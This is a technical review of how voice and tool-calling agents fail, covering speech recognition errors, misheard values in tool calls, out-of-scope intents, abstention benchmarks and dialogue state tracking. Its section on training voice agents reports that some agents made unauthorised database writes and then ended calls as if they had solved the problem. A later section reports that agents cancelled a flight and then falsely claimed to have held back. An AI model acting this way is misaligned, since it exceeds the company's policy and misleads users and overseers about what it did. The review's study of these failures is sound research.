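Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained output on open models, using the same prompt and required format, and found that constrained output matched or beat unconstrained output. Part of the disagreement is about scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to recover right answers from malformed output. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. A developer whose program needs JSON would probably prefer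 the masked version. But free text scored 61.5%, so requiring the format still reduced accuracy.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from reasoning problems, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where the schema encodes part of what makes a call correct. In the Berkeley tool-call results, enforcing a schema increased Qwen3-8B's correct calls. By contrast, *Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports that tool-calling accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5% when models wrote YES or NO beside the name of every tool instead of producing a JSON call. A replication with 14 models, *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026), supports the finding. But the method also moves the choice of tool into a separate step and makes the model consider every tool, so the improvement may not come from dropping JSON.

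### Newer models

The loss seems smaller in more capable models. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing in JSON, even with the format enforced. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths fell by 59.4 points with an enforced XML format. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Without enforcement, the same format lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON.

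Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The model solved 96.2% in free text and 91.0% when the prompt asked for detailed JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before answering, the JSON score was 94.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loss on the easier maths set in the main experiment, but two later reruns with the longest schema scored about 30 points lower. Fan attributes that drop to changes in the provider's service.

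None of Fan's tests used constrained decoding. No published work appears to measure how it affects accuracy in GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it is unknown whether the strongest current models still lose accuracy under it.

### Reasoning first and formatting later

The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer field, as in Fan's test of GPT-4o. This is not always enough. Reddy and colleagues' maths schema already listed steps before the answer, and their models still lost accuracy under the mask.

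The paper's method, which starts with an unconstrained draft, raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on Math500 from 47.6% to 58.6% and a 1-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the second pass added about 13% to the running time of constrained decoding alone.

Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-step method and found that it improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a single-pass version that applies the mask only after the model has finished reasoning. This version added fewer than 15 tokens.

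Rewriting a draft into the required format can introduce errors. In four models that Reddy and colleagues examined, between 16% and 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong final answer. Ordinary code can do the conversion without this risk if the draft is regular enough for a program to read. In the calendar test, converting the unconstrained calls with code preserved their 91.5% accuracy.

A rewrite also rarely repairs a bad draft. In the same four models, at most 3.3% of wrong drafts led to a right answer. If an agent's draft says Tuesday when the caller said Thursday, the rewrite will most likely produce a well-formed booking for Tuesday.

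## The right action with a misheard value

When the user speaks, an agent can go wrong before the language model has read anything. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, give a hypothetical example. A user wants a package delivered to 15 Oak Street, but because of background noise the assistant mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty". Suppose the assistant is a cascade, a voice system built from separate speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis components. The recogniser returns "send a package to fifty Oak Street", which is a perfectly ordinary request. The language model chooses the delivery tool and might produce this call:

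```
{"name": "send_package",
 "input": {"street_number": 50, "street": "Oak Street"}}
```

The call satisfies the schema, so the delivery program sends the package to the wrong house. Every stage after the recogniser handles its input correctly, but the recogniser passes on only text, so none of them can recover "fifteen" without asking the user again.

### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate. They line up its transcript with a correct one, using as few edits as possible, and count the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I). They then divide the total by N, the number of words in the correct transcript:

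word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add any number of words. The Oak Street request has seven words, so hearing "fifty" for "fifteen" gives a rate of 1/7, or about 14%. Hearing "the package" for "a package" gives the same rate, but the package still goes to the right address.

Errors in the important words are even harder to see in an average over many sentences. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recognition systems on 106 dictated English messages. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so a system that got every name wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of 1.7%. Deepgram's recogniser got 81.4% of the name words right, compared with 91.1% of the other words, but this gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to its error rate.

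Speech recognisers are much better than they were in older dialogue systems. In 2007, Bohus put the typical word error rate in those systems at 15% to 40%, and higher for non-native speakers or in noise. When Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems in autumn 2026, using default settings and messages read by one speaker in a quiet room, the error rates were between 6.9% and 13.6%. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers counted "seven" in place of "7" as an error.

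Performance still varies widely with the conditions. When the same speaker whispered, three commercial services left out 26% to 28% of the words, while seven of the other systems left out at most 3%. Two of the three services cut off at least the last three words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages. Such a cut leaves no visible gap in the text, so an agent might receive "Cancel my order" from a user who had said "Cancel my order if it hasn't shipped."

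Recognisers can also add words that nobody said. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems, most from 2025 or earlier. When a recording stopped in the middle of a sentence, the recognisers sometimes completed it with likely words. The researchers warn that an agent needs to know whether the user said "delete" or "delete all", and describe a transcript that turned "no I can" into "no I can't". The average word error rate in English was 4.1% on clearly read sentences and 19.9% on conversation. Human listeners averaged an error rate of 4.7% on samples from the same benchmark, so most of the speech was clear enough to understand.

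### Error sources in two telephone systems

Word error rate doesn't show whether a dialogue system noticed its mistakes. Bohus investigated this by labelling the source of every misunderstanding and non-understanding in the 4,012 utterances of 226 RoomLine dialogues. The callers were first-time users working through set scenarios. He repeated the analysis on 186 calls to Let's Go, which gave bus times to real callers in Pittsburgh outside business hours.

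He distinguished four sources:

- The request was outside the application. For example, a caller asked for a room on "Monday or Tuesday", but RoomLine could not handle "or".
- The wording was outside the grammar. A caller said "erase reservation", but the system knew only "cancel" and "delete".
- The recogniser returned the wrong words, such as "Friday morning" for "Thursday morning".
- The end-pointer, the component that detects where speech starts and stops, cut the utterance in the wrong place.

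| Source of the error | RoomLine: misunder­standings | RoomLine: non-under­standings | Let's Go: misunder­standings | Let's Go: non-under­standings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the application | 6.7% | 16.8% | 10.7% | 14.4% |
| Outside the grammar | 6.1% | 15.3% | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| Speech recognition | 84.5% | 62.2% | 73.5% | 55.0% |
| End-pointing | 2.7% | 5.7% | 9.5% | 19.3% |

Speech recognition caused the most errors in every column. End-pointing caused more trouble in Let's Go, probably because many people called from the street on mobile or public phones.

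Bohus also calculated how often each source led to each kind of failure. In RoomLine, 71.6% of the recognition errors became misunderstandings, where the system had a usable but false interpretation, and the rest became non-understandings. The other three sources led to misunderstandings 42% to 47% of the time. Let's Go showed the same pattern.

The recogniser's design helps explain the difference. It could return only words in its vocabulary, and it favoured word sequences that callers were likely to say, so its mistakes often looked like sensible requests. Bohus gives an example from the CMU Communicator, an earlier system for planning air travel. A caller said "Urbana Champaign", which was not in the vocabulary, and the recogniser returned "okay in that same pay". The language understanding component extracted no meaning from this, so the system asked again. Later, the caller gave the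 destination as "Huntsville", also not in the vocabulary. The recogniser returned "Seoul", and the system started planning a trip to South Korea.

The fixed vocabulary acted much like an output constraint on the recogniser. It guaranteed that the recogniser would return a known word, even if that word was wrong. In the second case, it replaced a city the system could not handle with one it could. If the recogniser had been able to return "Huntsville", the system could have reported that it could not handle that city.

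The 28.4% includes only the cases where RoomLine could not form a usable interpretation. The system also discarded interpretations with low confidence scores, which raised the share of non-understandings from 10.1% to 17.2% of all utterances. About 40% of the discarded interpretations were correct.

These percentages describe two systems from one university, with recognisers that are now obsolete. The RoomLine recogniser had an average word error rate of 20.7% for native speakers and 42.3% for non-native speakers. A current recogniser would make far fewer mistakes on the same calls and would probably recognise the name Huntsville. But it also favours likely words, so there is little reason to expect its remaining mistakes to be easier to notice.

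### Misheard words in tool calls

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured how such mistakes affect a language model that calls tools. They used 594 spoken English requests, most of which needed a single tool call. Given correct transcripts, the open model Qwen2.5-7B produced the right action for 82.3% of the requests. With transcripts from three speech recognisers, whose word error rates ranged from 6.3% to 8.1%, that share fell to between 71.9% and 74.9%.

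The researchers then made small, controlled edits to the correct transcripts of 210 of the requests. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, changing "the" to "a" and changing "22" to "32" each give a word error rate of 20%, but only the second edit changes the temperature in the tool call.

| Part of the request edited | Fall in correct actions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 |
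| Number, date or identifier | 21.9 |
| Name | 17.1 |
| Words that select the action | 12.4 |
| Other argument value | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Other unimportant word | 1.4 |

A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave almost the same ranking.

Wang and colleagues classified the 216 cases in which an edit turned a correct action into an incorrect one. The most common error was a wrong argument value, with 103 cases. Arguments were missing or invalid in 48 cases, the model chose the wrong tool in 42, and in 17 it made a call when it should not have or failed to make one when it should have. Only 6 outputs were malformed.

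An output constraint could therefore have improved the form of at most 54 of the 216 results, by blocking malformed calls and invalid arguments. The model would still have had to fill in the corrected calls from a transcript with the wrong words in it. The other 162 results, three quarters of the total, had no error that a schema could detect. Both models are small, and the test allowed only one response, so the agent could not recover by asking the user a question.

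Other tests have found a much smaller loss from speech. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converted a written tool-calling benchmark into synthetic speech and gave both versions to three models that accept audio directly. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. One reason is that the scoring gave partial credit for text values close in meaning to the correct ones, which suits a search query better than an order number. But when a model succeeded in text and failed in speech, a wrong argument value was again the most common fault. It accounted for 57.2% of such failures in Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 54.3% in GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 39.5% in Qwen3-Omni.

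The loss is much larger when a value has to be exact. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), Ray and Barres had voice agents call simulated customers to collect missing details, such as names, email addresses and identification codes. An agent that received the same 200 tasks as text completed all of them. In the voice version, the first value the agent recorded was wrong for 69% of fields with OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, 65% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 42% with xAI's Grok voice model. The agents could still correct a value before submitting it, so these are not final error rates.

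Some kinds of value were far harder than others. Ray and Barres ran each task as an ordinary call, with heavy background noise, and with interruptions. The agents succeeded in all three conditions for 60% of the date tasks, but for only 2% of those with medication names. They had no list of medications to choose from. A developer could add one to the schema to rule out names that do not exist, but an agent could then replace a garbled name with that of a different, real drug, much as "Huntsville" became "Seoul".

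Errors also accumulate when a call needs several values. When a call had three fields, the agents got 75% of fields right but only 53% of whole calls, because one wrong field makes the record wrong. Identity checks have the same weakness. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of complete voice calls, one cascade failed to authenticate the caller in 27% of the conversations it finished.

### From a misheard value to a repeated call

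A single tool call shows where an error ends up, but not how it affects the rest of the conversation. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SpeechGym* by running the same customer service tasks for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks in both text and speech. Both versions used the same tools, databases and scoring, so only the channel between the caller and the agent changed.

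The agent was Qwen3-Omni, a speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces audio without a separate transcription step. A second copy of the model played the caller. The agent still wrote its tool calls and received their results as text, so noise could not corrupt a value between the agent and the database. A wrong argument had to come from mishearing or faulty reasoning.

| Share of runs with each failure | Text | Speech |
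|---|---|---|
| Misheard value | 2% | 32% |
| Tool error | 26% | 42% |
| Repeating the same failed call | 18% | 29% |

Typically, the agent chose the right tool and the right argument but made one mistake in the value, such as a wrong digit in a postcode or a wrong character in an order number. The call was well formed, so it reached the database, which had no matching record and returned an error. The agent then sent the same call again. It could keep doing this until it reached the 50-step limit, and the run scored zero.

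The error message exposed the misunderstanding, but only after the agent had acted on it, and it didn't identify the cause. When an agent learns only that an order does not exist, it may have misheard the caller, the caller may have misremembered the order, or the database may be wrong. Repeating the same action tests none of these possibilities.

Mishearing can explain only some of the failures in the table. Tool errors occurred in 26% of the text runs, where there was nothing to mishear, and speech raised that rate by 16 percentage points. Repeated calls also occurred in the text runs and rose by 11 points with speech. The model that played the caller may also have mispronounced some of the misheard values.

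Fan and colleagues describe another failure, in which the agent heard the request correctly but should have refused it. When a caller was insistent, the agent sometimes made an unauthorised write (a database change that company policy did not allow), then ended the phone call as if it had solved the problem. These writes used real tools with valid arguments. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that forming a tool call does not establish that the agent was authorised to make it. Fan and colleagues suggest that an emotional voice puts more pressure on the agent than a transcript would. But they had no matching figure for text, so the agent may give in just as often when the request is typed.

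### Training the agent to recover

Fan and colleagues then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that lead to better results more likely. The agent attempted each task four times. The training method compared the score of each attempt, r, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all four:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

The method makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If attempts score only 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group of four failed attempts gives the method no difference in scores to compare. This happened so often that only 16% of the groups were useful for training.

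The researchers therefore added 0.1 to the score for each tool call that succeeded and subtracted 0.1 for each one that failed. In their example, four attempts that failed the task score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The mean is 0.125, so training favours the first and third attempts. With this change, 99.6% of the groups were useful.

Failed database lookups expose many of the mishearings. A misheard order number usually matches no order, so the call fails and the agent loses 0.1. But if a misheard value produces a working call, like the delivery to 50 Oak Street, the agent would gain 0.1. Only the check at the end of the run, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one, would penalise the error.

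To find out whether the agent had merely adapted to its training environment, the researchers tested it on τ-Voice, a separate benchmark with different simulated callers, telephone-quality audio and its own scoring program.

| Result on τ-Voice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 24% | 53% |
| Tasks with an unauthorised write | 23% | 10% |
| Tasks where the agent got stuck repeating a call | 14% | 5% |
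| Recovery after a mishearing | 42% | 62% |

The agent had the same tools before and after training, so the improvement came from how it handled the conversation, not from tighter limits on its actions. It learned to ask callers to spell their names, retry a search with a corrected spelling, and look up a customer by a different detail when the first search failed. None of these methods appeared in the scoring criteria. The agent also took 24 turns per task instead of 26, so longer attempts don't explain the improvement.

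This is good evidence that developers can reduce the effects of upstream errors before they reach the final action, but weaker evidence that the agent hears better. The researchers did not track how often the agent misheard a value on τ-Voice, so it may have made just as many mistakes and repaired more of them.

The test also used the same underlying tasks as the training. Each conversation was new, but the agent could have learned procedures specific to those tasks. Fan and colleagues trained only one model, and every caller was simulated. Real callers hesitate, change their minds and lose patience when an agent asks them to spell something twice, so the gains could be smaller in practice.

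Even after training, the agent failed 47% of the tasks. It still made an unauthorised write in 10% of them, and the database accepted those writes because the calls themselves were valid.

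## Choosing the wrong action: misclassified intents and requests outside the list

An agent can receive every word of a request correctly and still choose the wrong action. It may confuse two actions on its list, or pick a listed action when none fits the request. A strict output constraint makes the second error more likely, because a system that can only produce listed actions cannot say that it is unable to handle a request. RoomLine sometimes made this error when callers asked for something outside the application.

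### How a closed list produces a winner

Intent classification assigns a request to one intent from a fixed list. A typical classifier gives each of the n listed intents a raw score, s, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

P(intent i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The sum in the denominator covers only the listed intents, so their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the user said.

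Suppose a banking assistant has three intents and a user asks "how are my sports teams doing", a query from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019). The scores in the table are invented, and its last two columns add a "none of these" option with a raw score of 3 in one and 0 in the other.

| Intent | Raw score | Probability, three intents | Probability, "none" scores 3 | Probability, "none" scores 0 |
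|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a balance | 1 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Transfer money | −1 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Report a lost card | −2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| None of these | 3 or 0 | not offered | 0.86 | 0.24 |

With three intents, checking a balance gets a probability of 0.84. The softmax function uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score, as if the request suited all three intents well, would not change the probabilities. A probability of 0.84 therefore means that checking a balance fits the request much better than the other two intents do, but it may still fit badly.

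The extra option solves the problem only if the classifier scores it above the other options. A score of 3 is easily high enough, but at 0 the classifier picks another option and the user hears a bank balance.

A language model that must call a tool is in a similar position. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.90 to a plain reply saying it cannot look up sports results, 0.06 to the balance tool and 0.04 to all other tools combined. An ideal constraint that blocks plain replies divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.10, which raises the balance tool's probability from 0.06 to 0.60.

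### Confused, unlisted and ambiguous requests

The remedy for a wrong action depends on whether the list covers the request. For example, suppose an agent can create, change and cancel room bookings. A caller says, "I can't make Thursday any more, put me down for Friday," and the agent cancels the Thursday booking but doesn't book Friday. It has confused two listed intents, change and cancel, and a better classifier would have chosen correctly.

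If the caller asks for coffee in the meeting room, none of the three listed actions is right. Ranking them better would not help, so the agent has to decline or pass the caller to someone else.

"I need to do something about Thursday's room" is ambiguous because it fits a change and a cancellation equally well. The right action may well be on the list, but the agent has to ask which one the user means. An ambiguous request may produce two similar probabilities, which a program can detect, but a request outside the list can produce one probability far above the rest, as the sports question did.

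### Out-of-scope requests in 2019

Most public datasets for intent classification once contained only requests that matched a listed intent, so a system could score well without rejecting anything. Larson and colleagues therefore collected 23,700 short queries from crowd workers for a dataset usually called CLINC150. Of these queries, 22,500 belonged to 150 intents in areas such as banking, travel and cooking, and the other 1,200 belonged to none.

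The out-of-scope queries resemble the in-scope ones in style and often in topic. For example, one listed intent covers texting "mom", but none covers the query "create a contact labeled mom".

Larson and colleagues compared three ways of rejecting such queries. The first added "none of these" as a 151st intent, with out-of-scope queries as its training examples. The second discarded the model's best guess when its probability fell below a threshold. The third used a separate classifier to decide whether a query was in scope before the model chose an intent. The table shows results for BERT, an early language model that they trained further on the dataset.

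| Method (BERT) | Accuracy on in-scope queries | Out-of-scope queries caught |
|---|---|---|
| 151st intent, 100 out-of-scope training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| 151st intent, 250 out-of-scope training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Probability threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate classifier first, with fewer in-scope training examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |

The system that caught the most out-of-scope requests, 66.0%, used the open-source toolkit Rasa with 250 out-of-scope examples. Its in-scope accuracy was 90.9%.

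The test set had 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope queries. After training that included 100 examples of the 151st intent, BERT got about 140 of the in-scope queries wrong and assigned 597 of the out-of-scope queries to a listed intent. Out-of-scope queries made up 18% of the test set but 81% of the errors. A developer who tested only in-scope queries would have measured 96.9% accuracy and missed the out-of-scope errors.

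The imbalance in the training data explains part of the weakness. The data had 15,000 in-scope examples and only 100 for the out-of-scope category, which had to cover everything else a user might ask. When the researchers removed in-scope examples, most systems detected more out-of-scope queries. Good out-of-scope examples were also hard to collect, since only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote to be out of scope actually were.

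Current language models don't need such training examples, because they can compare a request with the descriptions of the available tools. The best models are far more reliable than these classifiers were at detecting when no available tool fits a request.

### Wrong intents and wrong slot values

*Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared the damage from intent errors and slot errors. The researchers built an agent that booked film tickets for simulated users, and they corrupted the output of the language understanding stage at chosen rates before it reached the agent. A conversation succeeded only if the agent booked a ticket that met all of the user's requirements.

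An agent trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 91% of the time when its input had no errors, 79% when 10% of intents and 10% of slots were wrong, and 76% when 20% of each were wrong. Under the same conditions, a hand-written agent's success rate fell from 41% to 21% and then 12%. The trained agent had learned to confirm details when the input was unreliable, which made its conversations slightly longer.

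The researchers then varied one error rate at a time. Raising the intent error rate from 0% to 20% had little effect on the trained agent, while the same increase in the slot error rate clearly reduced its success. The most damaging slot error was a wrong value in the right slot, such as the wrong film title. A missing value did less harm, probably because the agent could detect that it was missing and ask again.

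The study shows that an error does more damage when it leaves no visible gap in the dialogue state. It does not establish that choosing the wrong action is harmless, because its "intents" were mostly conversational moves, such as giving a film title or asking for a start time. The agent's only task was to book tickets, so it could never confuse booking with cancelling.

### Spoken commands in simulated homes

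In a smart home, the list of possible actions depends on which devices are installed. In *MIST*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 conversations in which a user speaks commands to a home assistant. The speech is synthetic, with hesitations, several accents and added noise. The assistant also receives a written description of the home, the current state of every device and the conversation so far. It must reply and, where appropriate, write the calls that operate the devices.

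Often the correct response is to leave the devices alone. The user may ask to turn on a light that is already on, or say "turn on the light" in a home with several. An assistant that did nothing would have left the home in the right state in 71.6% of the turns. All five open-weight models scored lower, from 48.8% to 60.9%, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 57.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%.

Unneeded actions made up at least 46% of the faulty calls from each open-weight model. The next most common fault was operating the wrong device, which could mean unlocking the wrong door. The larger Gemini models made fewer errors of both kinds, and their most common fault was setting a wrong value, such as the wrong volume.

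The prompt told every model to ask about ambiguous commands and "never guess". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still missed 93.3% of the ambiguous requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 10.6% of the cases that called for a clarifying question. Some of Pro's misses may be mistakes in the benchmark, because human reviewers judged about 8% of a sample of the benchmark's reference responses to be wrong.

All three Gemini 2.5 models failed more than 70% of the time when they should have told the user that something did not exist. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a failure to detect missing devices, and say the models often tried to force an action instead. The figure is uncertain because another model labelled the replies, and its instructions described this category only as a missing routine, such as a schedule that the user wants to delete. It may have mislabelled some correct replies about missing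 devices.

Giving a model tools does not necessarily lead to unneeded calls. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) attached tools to questions that 19 models should have answered directly. Most models rarely called a tool, but the Llama 3.1 models showed a pattern of always calling one. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B differed by 89 percentage points on these questions. Such a large gap between models of similar size suggests that training matters a great deal.

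### Newer models

The models in MIST date from 2025 or earlier. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,100 written requests in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. One category has 150 ambiguous requests. Some are complaints, such as "The room is too dark", and others leave out a detail, such as the cooking time in a request to heat lunch in the oven.

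Each model worked in two ways. In one, it received a full description of the home and had to respond in a single step. In the other, it received only a list of rooms and devices and used tools to look up their current state before acting or asking a question.

| Success on ambiguous requests | Single step | With look-up tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% |
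| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| GLM-5 | 49.3% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.7% | 52.0% |

All of the 13 models except MiniMax-M2.7 did better with the tools. The full description already included every fact about the home that the tools supplied, so the improvement probably came from working in steps and checking the relevant devices before choosing an action. These results are much better than Flash-Lite's in MIST, but the requests here were typed and the scoring was different, so the difference doesn't measure how much models have improved.

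*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems for work such as managing files or making bookings. In one version of each pair, the agent should carry out the request. In the other, a single change, such as a missing tool or an ambiguous instruction, means the agent should refuse or ask instead. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

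| Pairs handled correctly | Necessary tool missing | Ambiguous action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5 | 78.8% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Mean of all 17 models | 67% | 39% |

Missing tools were the easiest of the eight categories in the study. A model can detect a missing tool by comparing the request with its list of tools, whereas an ambiguous instruction appears to match a tool. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted them once, so a difference of a few points between two models means little, but the gap between the two columns is large and appears in every row.

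Across all categories, the models averaged 80.6% in cases where they should act and 59.1% in cases where they should not. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

### Listing "ask", "decline" and "hand over" as actions

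A developer can add the missing responses to the list, with one tool to ask the user a question, one to decline the request and one to transfer the conversation to a person. This is worth doing because a strict constraint can otherwise make the right response impossible. But the model may still choose the wrong action. Li's model, for example, accepted the forbidden burger order even though the schema offered a clarification status.

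The single-step version of SMH-Bench tests this choice directly. The prompt told models to label every response as either "clarification" or "execution" and explained when to use each. The table counts wrong choices by the four models whose errors *SMH-Bench* classifies in detail.

| Wrong choices | Asked instead of acting | Acted instead of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 |
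| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 |

The paper attributes such errors to models acting on too little information, but this explanation fits only Claude Sonnet 4.6 well. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked unnecessary questions more than twice as often as they acted too soon. Prompting every model to ask more questions would probably help Claude Sonnet 4.6 but make those two more tiresome to use.

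In the same runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 used a wrong argument name 73 times. A strict schema would have blocked all of those errors, but it would have allowed all 111 of the model's wrong choices between asking and acting, because both labels were valid.

Agents can also neglect a hand-over tool. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, customer service conversations in which the user wanted something the system did not support, such as choosing an aisle seat. The agents had a tool for transferring the user to a person and instructions to use it for requests they could not handle, but they succeeded in only about 20% of these conversations.

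That figure probably understates how often the agents behaved sensibly. An agent that truthfully said it could not reserve seats and then finished the rest of the booking would have failed because it made no transfer.

Success rose substantially when Kim and colleagues had another model read the conversation and insert a note that identified the problem and recommended a transfer. The transfer tool had been available all along, so the agents had lacked a reliable prompt to use it at the right moment. But every conversation in the main test contained a problem, so the test could not measure how often the second model would interrupt an ordinary request.

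A model's internal activations may already contain the information needed for a better choice. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use these activations to predict whether a task required a tool, before the model generated any text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. Steering the models with this signal cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. The tasks tested whether a model could answer without a tool, so it is uncertain whether a similar signal exists for unsupported or ambiguous requests.

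Training can also improve the decision to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. On a test that also included complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Other methods had similar asking rates but much lower overall accuracy, so a high asking rate alone is weak evidence that an agent knows when to ask.

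Asking works only if the agent notices that something is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks or made them vague. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). Unclear goals often stopped the agents from finishing. When the instructions were unclear about restrictions, such as which files were off limits, completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the intended restrictions fell by 73.0 points.

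Huang and colleagues estimated that fully answering every question the agents asked would have let them complete some of the unfinished work but prevented few of the violations, partly because the scoring included restrictions that nobody had mentioned to the agents. They could hardly have known to ask about those. How often agents asked also varied more between harnesses than between models, so a developer can't assume that a model will ask as often in a new product as it did in a published test.

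An agent can also decline too late, after it has already acted. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the user asked to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs in which they should not have acted, agents acted first and then claimed to have held back. Liu and colleagues also found no sign that agents held back more reliably when a task would change something. Agents correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

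## State-tracking errors: how one mistake persists across turns

A mistake in one turn does more damage when later turns depend on it, and in a dialogue system they depend on it through the dialogue state. *Do you follow me?* (Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre, 2022), a survey of state tracking, describes two ways to produce that state. After every turn, a tracker can either work out the state from the whole conversation or revise the previous state. Revising is usually faster because most of the state stays the same, but it makes the tracker's earlier output part of its next input.

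*Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a tracker that revises its stored state after each turn. For every slot, it picks one of four operations: carry the old value over, delete it, mark it as "don't care", or update it with a new value. Suppose that in a hotel search the area is set to east and the price to cheap, and the user then says, "Any price is fine, but I need parking." The tracker should carry over the area, mark the price as "don't care" and update the parking slot to "yes".

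If the user had asked for a hotel in the west several turns earlier but the tracker had recorded the area as east, carrying that value over would preserve the mistake. This tracker reads only the previous state and the last two turns, so the original request is no longer in its input. Every later database query would search for hotels in the east.

### Joint goal accuracy

Researchers usually score trackers by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns after which every slot in the state is right. This is a sensible standard for an agent that will put all the values into one booking.

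If each of n slots is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right is pⁿ. It falls quickly as a developer adds slots:

| Number of slots | All right, if each is right 97% of the time | All right, if each is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 30 | 40% | 74% |

In practice, the gap between accuracy on individual slots and accuracy on the complete set is just as wide, even though real errors are not independent. For hotel searches, the 2019 tracker got 97.35% of individual slots right but the complete set right in only 49.53% of turns.

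Jacqmin and colleagues point out that accuracy per slot looks too good because users leave most slots unmentioned in any given turn. They add that joint goal accuracy can be too harsh because it counts an uncorrected mistake again after every later turn. In a ten-turn conversation, one lasting mistake in the second turn gives a score of 10%, while the same mistake in the last turn gives 90%. The lower score does reflect the risk to the user, though, since any booking made after the second turn would be wrong.

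### The call about Huntsville

The CMU Communicator's mishearing of "Huntsville" as "Seoul" shows how a wrong value can survive even when the user objects. In the rest of the call, which Bohus prints, the system repeated the wrong destination in its next question: "traveling to Seoul. What day did you need to travel?" The caller objected and asked for Birmingham instead, but the recogniser returned "the traveling to berlin p.m.", with so little confidence in "to berlin" that the language understanding component ignored those words. It kept "p.m.", so the system told the caller they were travelling in the afternoon.

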